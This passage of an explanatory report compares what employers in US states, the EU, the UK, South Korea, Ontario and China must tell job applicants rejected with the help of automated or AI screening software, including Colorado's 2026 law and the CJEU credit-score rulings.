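A true reason can also help someone decide whether to retrain or apply elsewhere, even if they still resent the decision.

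This defence does not cover false or empty reasons. An applicant who reads "closer matches" after failing for some other reason may feel respected, but the employer has withheld the useful fact. The message may also keep them applying for jobs they have little chance of getting. The employer could not tell from fairness ratings alone whether its explanation was good or merely soothing.

### Imagined and real rejections

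The people who played Ms or Mr Huber had not prepared for interviews and did not need the job. Their self-esteem was hardly at stake, so the experiment could easily miss the harm that personal reasons for a rejection can do to real applicants. The scenario also told them whether AI had made the decision, which many real applicants have to guess. The Graz paper acknowledges that the method is limited, but cites research defending scenarios as a way to study attitudes and behaviour.

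Online participants may not read carefully. In the first experiment by Lavanchy and colleagues, 160 of 409 people failed attention checks. The results were similar when the researchers included these people, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the aversion.

Romero tried to repeat part of the 2001 work with applicants whom a large company in the American Midwest had rejected at the first stage. Some received the standard letter. Others received a letter that defended the selection process, described circumstances that had prevented the company from hiring them, or did both. A week later, Romero sent a questionnaire to all 1,069 applicants, and 160 replied. The content of the letter made no significant difference to any fairness rating or to applicants' willingness to recommend the company.

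With 160 replies, the study had roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on outcome fairness in the Graz AI scenarios. The result is therefore some evidence that reasons matter less in real life, but does not directly contradict the Graz experiment. Romero left out the description of successful candidates, partly because applicants who thought themselves better qualified might sue. The response rate was also low, and those who replied may have felt differently from those who did not.

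Real applicants may also care more about the result than about how the employer reached it. In *Longitudinal Assessment of Applicant Reactions to Employment Testing and Test Outcome Feedback*, Bauer, Dolen and colleagues (1998) questioned 144 applicants for an entry-level accounting job before a test, after it, and again once they knew whether they had passed. The researchers suggest that once applicants know their result, their opinions of the procedure may have little effect on how they see the employer.

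These field studies tested letters, messages and ordinary selection tests, but none examined explanations of AI decisions. The AI experiments used imagined applications. An employer that already uses software to reject thousands of people could test explanations on real applicants by randomly varying how much of the true reason each rejection letter gives, then recording who asks for human review, who corrects an error and who applies again.

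## What must employers in the United States disclose?

No federal law gives every rejected job applicant a right to know why they were rejected. What an employer must disclose depends on the state or city, how the employer uses its software, and sometimes where the software's data came from. Colorado's new law comes closest to requiring a letter that the would-be technician in the earlier example could use. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as do California's new privacy rules on automated decisions.

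### Colorado's law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* became law in May 2026. It replaces a 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination that never took effect. The new law covers employment, housing, lending, insurance and other fields. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that it has no exemption for small employers. It also applies to nonprofits.

The law applies when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The law does not cover a tool that only summarises CVs for a recruiter, but it does cover one that adds a score which affects who gets an interview. It covers our technician's employer because the employer rejects everyone who scores below 60.

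Before using the software on applicants, the employer has to tell them clearly that it does so and how to get more information. A prominent link near the application form is enough. The advance notice does not have to include what the software measures or what the cut-off is, so an employer could comply with one sentence: "We use automated software to help decide whom we interview, and you can read more here."

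The employer must give more information to people it rejects. Within 30 days of the decision, it must send them a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. It must also explain their rights and give them a simple way to request the software's name, version and vendor, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. The law does not expressly require the employer to give reasons at this stage. "We rejected your application because our software gave it a low score" describes the decision and the software's role without telling the technician about the missing licence.

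Applicants can have factual errors corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. If the CV parser recorded 4 years' experience for someone who has 6, the employer has to correct the figure. The applicant cannot demand a higher score just because 42 seems harsh. Correcting the error would raise the score by 6 points to 48, which is still below the cut-off.

A rejected applicant can also ask for human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, look at the primary evidence, and not simply default to the software's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output, so the employer needs to know those factors even if it never has to put them in a letter.

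Much of this information has to come from the vendor. The law requires vendors to give employers what they reasonably need to write their notices. Vendors can withhold trade secrets if they tell the employer they are doing so. An employer that withholds a trade secret from an applicant must also tell the applicant that it is doing so.

### The Attorney General's rules

The legislature left the details to Colorado's Attorney General, whose department published draft rules in August 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* went well beyond the wording of the law. In the August version, an employer had to give rejected applicants:

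- the principal reasons, in specific terms
- their score, if it was among those reasons, and the personal data behind it
- any inference that contributed to the result, and the data that led to it
- any fact that led to automatic rejection

Citing "internal standards or policies" would not count as giving a reason. In the draft's example of an inference, an employer rejects someone because of assumptions about their socioeconomic status, drawn from their job history and where they live. The letter would have to disclose both the assumptions and the facts behind them, which would give the person good grounds for a complaint.

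However, the draft set a fairly low standard for specificity. It accepted "credit score and length of employment" as a sufficient reason. In another example, a software developer refused a promotion learns that the principal reasons are six years of performance scores and a technical test. She would not learn which mattered more or how far short she fell.

The draft was stricter about accuracy. An employer that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would break the rules, even if it sent a letter on time. This would be a problem for employers that ask a language model to justify a rejection, because the reasons the model gives may not be the real ones. According to *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, a tool would be unusable for employment decisions in Colorado if its vendor could not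 supply the principal reasons for each result.

The Attorney General issued a revised draft on 6 October, held a hearing on 26 October and adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026) quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, and notes that the rules were still not final on 3 December. The adopted text includes the requirement to explain the software's role within 30 days. It gives employers 15 days to answer a request for more information, whereas the August draft allowed ten business days for requests by email. As in the August draft, the employer must confirm a request for human review within 10 days, finish the review within 45 days and not use AI to help with it.

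It is less clear whether employers must still meet the four August requirements by putting principal reasons, scores, inferences and automatic grounds for rejection in the letter itself. Neither Staney nor PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports this, though PYMNTS confirms that the adopted rules set out when a company can decline human review. The October draft still treated scores, rankings and inferences as personal data that the employer had to hand over on request. Employers should treat the August wording as a cautious template and check it against the final text.

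The adopted rules also presume that a score, ranking or recommendation software produces about someone influenced the result if the employer looked at it before or during the decision. In the rules' own example, a hiring manager sees each candidate's AI score, and also studies work samples and interviews every candidate. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption.

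Useful evidence includes the other information the manager considered, whether the manager had enough time to consider it and the expertise and authority to disagree with the software, and past decisions that went against the software. This is close to the UK regulator's test of meaningful human involvement, except that Colorado puts the burden of proof on the employer.

### A rejection notice for Colorado

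The table shows a notice, based on the technician's score, that would comply with both the law and the August draft. "Act" refers to the section of the law and "Draft" to the rule in the August draft. By October, the disclosure rules had moved from Rule 6 to Rule 7, and the rules on applicants' rights from Rule 7 to Rule 8.

| Sentence in the notice | What it meets |
|---|---|
| We have decided not to interview you for the technician job. | The decision: Act 1704(3)(a), Draft 6.4(B)(1) |
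| Software read your CV, marked your test and calculated your score, and no employee reviewed your application before we made the decision. | The roles of software and people: Act 1704(3)(a), Draft 6.4(B)(2) |
| You scored 42, based on your licence status, work history and test answers. | The score and the data behind it: Draft 6.4(B)(6) |
| We automatically reject applicants who score below 60. | Automatic rejection: Draft 6.4(B)(8) |
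| The main reasons for your score were that we found no licence on your CV (0 points out of 20) and counted only 4 years' experience (12 points). | Principal reasons: Draft 6.4(B)(4) |
| If you have a licence, please send us a copy, because we need it to award those points. | Missing information: Draft 6.4(B)(9) |
| Use this link to see the software's name, version and vendor, and the types, categories and sources of data it used. | Further information: Act 1704(3)(b), Draft 6.4(C) |
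| At the same link, you can request the personal data we used and ask us to correct any factual errors. | Access and correction: Act 1704(3)(c) and 1705(1)(a)(I), Draft 6.4(D) |
| You can also ask there for a trained person, who has the authority to change the decision, to review it. | Human review: Act 1704(3)(c) and 1705(1)(a)(II), Draft 6.4(D) |

The employer can offer human review unconditionally, as in this notice, or only where it is commercially reasonable. The points are not strictly necessary either, since the draft would accept "no licence and limited experience". If the test had measured something less direct, such as reliability, the notice would also need a sentence like "We inferred from your answers to questions 4 to 9 that you may be less reliable than other applicants."

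The notice could still arrive too late. If the employer takes the full 30 days to send it, the applicant requests a review that day, and the employer takes another 45 days to respond, the answer comes 75 days after the rejection. The August draft required employers to suspend an unfavourable decision during the review "where possible". For a job opening, that would mean keeping an interview place free, and an employer in a hurry will probably say this was not possible.

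The review may also be narrower than applicants expect. In one of the draft's examples, a shop's software refuses someone a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the person's credit score was below the limit, and the review ends there. A reviewer of a hiring decision could likewise confirm only that the technician's score of 42 was below the cutoff of 60. A technician who wants a fuller review should say what the software missed and attach their licence if they have one.

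### Who will enforce it?

Only the Attorney General can enforce the new disclosure duties and rights, so applicants cannot sue under the law, though they keep their existing rights under discrimination law. If the Attorney General thinks an employer can fix a violation, the employer gets 60 days to do so before facing a case, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This arrangement lasts until 2030. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the Attorney General's department would need another two-fifths of a full-time post, which is very little for supervising employers, landlords, lenders and insurers across a state.

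Enforcement is also on hold because of a lawsuit. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 law, and the US Department of Justice also filed a complaint. KPA, which sells compliance software, dates the court order blocking enforcement to 27 April. According to Staney, enforcement will stay on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, also reported in October that enforcement was suspended, even though xAI's suit challenged the earlier law.

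KPA takes a different view of the order's importance, because the new law replaces the one the court blocked. Either way, an employer would be unwise to rely on the order, because it temporarily restrains the Attorney General but does not change when the new duties begin.

### Are Colorado's rules workable?

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, objected to much of the October draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), it asked for at least twelve months to comply after publication of the final rules, and complained that the Attorney General had not estimated what the rules would cost. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also asked for more time.

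The complaint about timing is fair, because employers had 43 days between the rules' adoption and their effective date, which is hardly enough to renegotiate a vendor contract. The Attorney General has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but as the Chamber points out, this promise does not bind anyone later. The 60-day period for correcting violations better protects employers that are trying to comply.

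Neither side has produced good figures on cost. If software rejects 9,000 of an employer's 10,000 applicants, 5% of them ask for human review, and each review takes 20 minutes, the 450 reviews would take 150 hours. That is about a month of work for one person, or less than a minute per applicant. Reviews that require an investigation of the software would cost far more, and a small employer might have nobody qualified to do them. The August draft allowed for this by making the employer's size, the cost and the availability of reviewers relevant to whether a review is commercially reasonable.

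The Chamber also objected to naming the sources of personal data, such as a particular data broker or former employer. It argued that the law's reference to "categories" would be pointless if employers had to name every source. This argument is weak, because the law lists the types, categories and sources of personal data, and nobody can tell from a source's name which categories of data it supplied. An applicant who learns only that an error came from "a data broker" also doesn't know where to send a correction. The Chamber has a stronger case against presuming that employers know where their vendors' data came from, since the law requires this information only to the extent that the vendor has provided it.

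The Chamber objects to disclosing scores because competitors or fraudsters could use them to work out how a model operates. This is sometimes possible, as the earlier example of two applicants comparing notes showed. But under the Chamber's alternative, employers would disclose only the categories of data behind a score. The technician would learn that the employer had considered "qualifications and work history", but not that the score was 42. Applicants could not tell whether they had narrowly missed the cut-off or had no chance.

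The Chamber also argued that the rules on human review go beyond the law, which it said requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. This omits half of the legal definition, which also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, understand the principal factors and not default to the software's output. The Chamber's objection is stronger against the rules' complete ban on AI assistance, which does not appear in the law and could stop a reviewer from using even a translation tool if that tool counts as automated decision-making technology.

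On the other side, the privacy group EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in calling for stronger rules. EPIC also testified at the October hearing. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, proposes strengthening the rules by having employers give reasons specific to each decision. Thornhill argues that a right to review is of little use unless people can identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it.

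Of the disputed points, this one matters most to applicants. Someone who knows that the employer found no licence can send a copy, but an applicant told only that software was involved has to guess what to send. Specific reasons also save the employer work, because they discourage hopeless requests and help the reviewer find the mistake. The Chamber's case for more time is strong, but it does not justify making the letter permanently vaguer.

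### California's privacy rules

California's rules are part of the state's consumer privacy law and apply to fewer employers. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the rules cover a business only if it has annual revenue of roughly $28 million, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing that information.

The software must also "substantially replace" human decision-making. It does not if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. California's rules therefore do not cover a decision in which such a recruiter weighs a score against the CV and an interview, but Colorado's do if the score affects the outcome. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) cited this difference when it asked Colorado to raise its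 threshold. Colorado's lower threshold covers many more decisions, but California's gives employers a reason to claim a thorough human review that may not have happened.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Its output affects the decision and is more than a trivial factor | It replaces human judgement, with no meaningful human involvement |
| Before the decision | That the employer uses such software, and how to learn more | Also the data that affect the output, how the employer uses the output, and the human's role |
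| After the decision | An account within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, without a request | On request, how the software processed the person's data, the output and how the employer used it |
| Human alternative | Review where commercially reasonable | An opt-out or a human appeal, with an exception for hiring |

California's advance notice is much more informative than Colorado's. Applicants in California should learn before applying whether the software's output is the only factor or one of several. Colorado gives more help afterwards, because employers must write to rejected applicants, including any who don't know they can ask.

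The hiring exception removes one of California's main protections. An employer does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. It must still give advance notice and answer requests for access. Our technician's employer could probably use the exception if its points predict performance and do not discriminate, but an applicant cannot easily check either condition.

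California also has civil-rights regulations that took effect in October 2025. According to the law firm Seyfarth, they clarify that existing discrimination law applies to automated systems in recruitment, hiring and promotion. Another California law concerns dismissal by AI.

### New York City and Illinois

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. At least ten business days before using a covered tool, an employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. An independent auditor must have compared the tool's results by sex and by race or ethnicity within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary. The law covers a tool only if its output is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules the human decision. It does not give rejected candidates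 a right to individual reasons.

Illinois has two relevant laws. Since 2020, employers that use AI to analyse recorded video interviews have had to tell applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. Since January 2026, the state's Human Rights Act has also required employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as recruitment and promotion, and has prohibited uses with a discriminatory effect. Like New York City, Illinois concentrates on what employers disclose in advance.

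### Going to court for disclosure

Two lawsuits against vendors could matter in every state. In January 2026, two job seekers sued Eightfold, whose software scores how well applicants match a job. They claim its scores are "consumer reports" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that covers background checks as well as credit.

If the courts accept this, federal law will require employers using such scores to tell applicants in a separate document that they intend to obtain a report, and to get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, an employer must send that person a copy and a summary of their rights. The technician would then see the wrong figure for experience before the decision became final, rather than up to 30 days later as in Colorado. After the rejection, the employer must name the company that supplied the report and explain how to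 dispute errors. People can also bring their own lawsuits over violations.

However, the law does not require the employer to explain how each fact affected the score. An applicant would learn little from a copy of a report that gives a rating without the facts behind it.

The dispute is over whether Eightfold is more like a credit bureau, which gathers and evaluates information about people in order to supply reports to others, or an ordinary supplier that only provides software for sorting an employer's own applications. The job seekers allege that Eightfold draws on data from outside the application, while Eightfold says that it uses information that candidates share or its customers provide. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance that the Act could cover hiring scores, but it withdrew the guidance in 2025, so the job seekers cannot rely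 on it.

*Mobley v. Workday* is a discrimination case, and disclosure comes only as part of the legal process. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. Workday denies that its software discriminates. In July 2024 a federal court in California let Mobley argue that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, even though it was not the employer. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

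In a group case like this, a court can order the vendor to hand over pass rates by age and documents about how the software works. Lawyers can then apply comparisons like the four-fifths rule. But this process takes years, confidentiality orders may cover the evidence, and someone has to suspect discrimination before a case can begin.

Colorado's law makes employers and vendors potentially liable under state discrimination law, in proportion to their fault. It also generally voids contract terms that make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. An employer that follows every disclosure rule can still lose a discrimination case, because the law expressly provides that compliance is no defence.

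## What must employers in Europe and other countries disclose?

In the European Union, many rejected applicants can already demand an explanation from the employer under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR has governed the use of personal data in every sector since 2018, and it protects people most when software alone makes the decision. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people whom a recruiter rejects with the help of AI, but this right is unlikely to have any practical effect before December 2027.

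### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71 gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but do not create duties themselves. The would-be technician in the earlier example scored 42 against a cut-off of 60. If nobody read the application, Article 22 almost certainly applies.

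An employer may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Consent is a doubtful basis in recruitment, because applicants may fear that refusing will cost them the job. Large employers have a better argument from necessity, which an employer with only 80 applications could hardly make. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist.

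If the employer relies on contract or consent, the applicant can contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a person to intervene. The employer needs extra justification to base the decision on "special categories" of data, which include health, ethnic origin and religion but not sex or age.

When the employer collects applicants' data, it must also tell them that it makes automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Applicants can ask for the same information later under Article 15, along with a copy of their data, and the employer normally has a month to reply. The technician could use the copy to find a CV-parsing error and have it corrected.

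### Is this a right to an explanation?

Scholars argued for years about whether "meaningful information about the logic involved" includes the reasons for one person's result. Goodman and Flaxman suggested in 2016 that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that it did not. They pointed out that the GDPR mentions "an explanation of the decision" only in recital 71, which is not binding. The employer must also give information about the logic when it collects the data, before there is a decision to explain. They argued that because Article 15 uses the same words as that requirement, it must also refer to how the system works in general.

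Selbst and Powles, also in 2017, interpreted the phrase according to its purpose and considered information meaningful if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining the system could be neatly separated from explaining the result, because someone who knows a fixed rule and their own data can work out why they failed.

The technician would learn on the narrow reading that the employer scores experience, licences and test results, and on the broad reading also that they lost 20 points for the missing licence. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, has since largely adopted the broad reading in two cases about credit scores.

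### When is a score itself a decision?

The earlier case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that predicts whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its clients decided whom to lend to.

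The CJEU (2023) rejected that argument. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The court held that calculating a score can meet all three conditions if someone else "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

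The ruling also closed a gap in the duty to explain. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, notes that the word "solely" had long caused concern, because a company might avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software produced.

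The CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. An employer that relies on automated rejections without meeting one of the three exceptions therefore breaks the law, even if it explains its decisions well.

### What does the employer have to explain?

The law firm Arthur Cox points out that the SCHUFA ruling left open how much information people can demand. The CJEU answered much of that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

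An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman needed the formula, her value for each factor, the ranges of data that received the same value, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a year to check the answer. The CJEU instead held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism worked and its result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets her understand which of her data the company used.

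A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be a sufficient explanation, because most people could not understand it. The court reached this conclusion partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The Dutch word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful", while the Spanish word stresses importance, and the English and German words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It added that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it.

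The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the woman how much the result would have changed with different data. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the technician that they would have passed if they had a licence. The employer's short points table would probably also be acceptable, because the court objected to formulas that people cannot follow.

The words "actually applied", like Colorado's draft rules, could cause problems for employers that ask a language model to justify rejections afterwards. The ruling does not say how an employer should prove that its explanation reflects how the decision was made, and the woman has no right to see everything she would need to check it.

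A company cannot refuse a request simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the information it wants to withhold to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. The court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, because this balancing has to happen case by case.

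The same procedure applies to other people's data. To explain why the technician came eleventh, for example, an employer might need to reveal something about the ten applicants ranked above them. It could probably disclose that tenth place required 75 points, but a regulator or court would have to decide whether the technician could see the other applicants' records.

Enforcement can take more than five years, and few job applicants would wait that long. An Austrian court ruled in favour of the phone customer in October 2019, but she was still trying to get a proper answer when the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

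### A recruiter who follows an AI ranking

Both rulings concern credit, but their reasoning also fits recruitment. Suppose software ranks 500 applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 40 CVs and invites ten people to an interview. The recruiter made a real choice among the 40, but the ranking alone eliminated the other 460, so their rejections are probably automated decisions under the GDPR. Each of them could ask for an explanation of their rank.

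The position is less certain for the 30 people whose CVs the recruiter read but rejected. If the recruiter invited the top ten, a court could find that the recruiter drew strongly on the ranking. If the recruiter passed over several of the top ten after comparing the CVs with the job requirements, the ranking looks more like advice. Frequent agreement with the software does not prove that the recruiter drew strongly on it, because a careful recruiter may choose the same people that a good system ranks highly. The employer would have a better defence if it could show what else the recruiter considered.

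Which company owes the explanation depends on who controls the data. Many vendors run software on an employer's behalf, using data the employer supplies. The employer then has to answer the applicant and needs a contract that obliges the vendor to help. A vendor that builds its own profiles of workers and sells scores to many employers looks more like SCHUFA, and may have to explain the scores itself.

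If the recruiter weighs the score against other evidence for every applicant, Article 22 probably does not apply. Applicants can still ask for a copy of their personal data, including the score, but the employer may not have to explain how the software produced that score. The AI Act is meant to cover many of these cases.

### The AI Act and Article 86

The AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as "high-risk" and regulates them more strictly. DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* lists the employment uses, which include recruitment, selecting candidates, evaluating and monitoring workers, allocating tasks, and deciding on promotion or dismissal. Some tools that perform only minor procedural tasks are exempt, but tools that profile applicants are not.

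The technician's employer might fall outside the Act for a different reason. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and a points table written entirely by people probably does not qualify. The GDPR still applies, because it covers automated decisions whether or not they involve AI. Using a CV parser or test-marking program based on machine learning could bring the process under the AI Act.

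According to the European Commission's page *Article 26*, employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. They must also inform people when such a system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. Telling applicants "we use AI to assess applications" might be enough, since the article does not require employers to describe the criteria.

According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can request an explanation after an employer makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision significantly affects them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". This applies even if the decision was not solely automated.

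Suppose a recruiter rejects the technician partly because of a low score from an AI system and partly because the technician cannot work nights. The employer would have to explain how the score influenced the recruiter. It should also mention the night shifts, because Article 86 refers to the elements of the decision, not just those of the score. The article sets no deadline for the reply and gives the applicant no right to human review.

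Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the GDPR may therefore limit the article's practical effect. That seems too pessimistic for recruitment, where many employers say that a person makes the final decision. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) wants explanations under Article 86 to let people challenge decisions effectively. If courts agree, employers would have to tell candidates more than that the AI gave them a low rating.

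### When do these duties apply?

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and worker management because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date. The postponement covers both notices in Article 26.

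The timing of Article 86 is more confusing. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision on dates, shows that the delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it formally took effect on 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the same date. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed.

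The Commission explained the consequence to national governments during negotiations on the change. Its slides, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), state that provisions such as Article 86 may already apply but "do not yet have practical effect". The slides are not binding and concerned the proposal, but their reasoning also fits the adopted law. An applicant who relied on Article 86 today would probably lose.

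Some applicants may have to wait even longer. The 2026 regulation confirms that a type of system on the market before the high-risk rules apply can stay in use without meeting them, unless its design changes significantly. The exemption, in Article 111, refers to "operators", which includes employers as well as vendors. An employer could therefore argue that it owes no explanation for an unchanged product launched in 2026.

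Other parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2026, vendors have had to design chatbots and AI interviewers so that people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. The Act has also banned most emotion recognition at work since February 2025.

The 2026 regulation did not rewrite applicants' rights under the GDPR, which it expressly leaves unaffected apart from specific provisions such as a new Article 4a. That article lets employers and vendors process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The article could make bias audits easier, but it does not require employers to do them.

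A separate proposal from November 2025 would change the GDPR itself, according to the compliance website agentliability-eu.pages.dev (2026). The proposal would let an employer claim that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The existing Article 22 continues to apply unless the EU adopts the proposal.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but relaxed its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, employers have been able to make most decisions by software alone without relying on one of the three exceptions. Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on special categories of data.

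In return, an employer must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in making it. The manager in the ICO's earlier example, who barely looks at the candidates rated red before rejecting them, would not count as meaningfully involved.

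UK law differs from EU law mainly in whether the employer may automate the rejection at all. A British employer can reject the technician automatically if it provides the safeguards, while a German employer must first show that an exception applies. British applicants can still request meaningful information about the logic involved. But the CJEU issued both credit rulings after the UK left the EU, so British courts may consider them and need not follow them.

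The ICO has also audited vendors, and in November 2024 it reported that some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics, while others guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names. It made almost 300 recommendations, including that companies tell candidates clearly how they use AI.

### South Korea, Ontario and China

Since March 2024, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has let people request an explanation of fully automated decisions. If such a decision significantly affects their rights or duties, they can also refuse it, unless it is based on consent, a legal provision or a contract. Organisations must publish the criteria and procedures for these decisions in advance.

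A second Korean law, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026 and treats hiring as a "high-impact" use. Under this law, affected people should be able to get a clear explanation of the main criteria behind an AI system's output, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. But most of its specific duties fall on companies that develop AI or supply AI products and services. An employer that only buys a hiring tool may count as a user, and applicants would then have to rely on the older law.

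The Canadian province of Ontario requires much less. Since January 2026, its Employment Standards Act has required employers with at least 25 employees to state in public job adverts whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. They do not have to say what the AI measures. Within 45 days of an applicant's last interview, they must tell the applicant whether they have made a hiring decision, but they do not have to give a reason.

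China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. Under Article 24, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision with a major effect on their interests, and can refuse a decision made only by automated means. The explanation clause omits the word "only", so it may also cover decisions in which a person took part. The article does not define an adequate explanation.

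### The regimes compared

| Regime | Trigger | Timing | Content | Exceptions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Software alone makes a significant decision, or its score largely determines one | When collecting data, and on request | The procedure actually applied and the personal data used | Regulator or court weighs trade secrets and others' data | Human intervention, challenge, complaint, court claim |
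| EU: AI Act (in practice from December 2027) | A significant decision based on a high-risk system's output | Notice of use, then explanation on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Cases the GDPR covers; some older systems | Complaint to an authority |
| UK | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | When collecting data, after the decision, and on request | Information about the decision and the logic | Limits to protect trade secrets and others' rights | Human intervention, challenge, complaint, court claim |
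| South Korea: data protection law | A fully automated decision with a significant effect | Criteria in advance, explanation on request | Main criteria and how the system used the data | No right to refuse if based on consent, law or contract | Refusal or human reconsideration |
| Ontario | AI screens, assesses or selects applicants | In the job advert | That the employer uses AI | Employers with fewer than 25 employees | Complaint to the labour ministry |
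| China | An automated decision with a major effect | On request | An explanation, not further defined | None specific to hiring | Refusal of a solely automated decision, court claim |
| Colorado (from January 2027) | Software's output is more than a trivial factor | Before use, and within 30 days of rejection | The decision and the software's role | Trade secrets; review only if commercially reasonable | Correction, human review, state enforcement |
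| California (from January 2027) | Software replaces human judgement | Before use, and on request | The logic, the output and its use | Some hiring tools need no opt-out or appeal | Opt-out or appeal, where available |

What triggers a duty to disclose can matter more to an applicant than what the employer must disclose. If a recruiter genuinely weighs the technician's score against other evidence, the technician currently has no clear right to an explanation of the score in the EU, the UK or South Korea. From January 2027, an employer in Colorado will have to describe the software's role in the same decision even if the technician doesn't ask. If software alone rejects the technician, the GDPR gives them a stronger claim to the actual reasons, but they have to know that they can ask.

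## What should people already employed be told?

Suppose the technician from the earlier examples gets a licence, applies again and gets the job. The employer's software now records how many repair visits the technician completes, how long each takes, where the van is and how customers rate the work. Other employers track keyboard activity or attention, according to WorkRise's *If left unchecked, algorithmic decisionmaking could perpetuate workplace bias*. The technician can reread the CV they sent when applying, but may never have seen most of these records.

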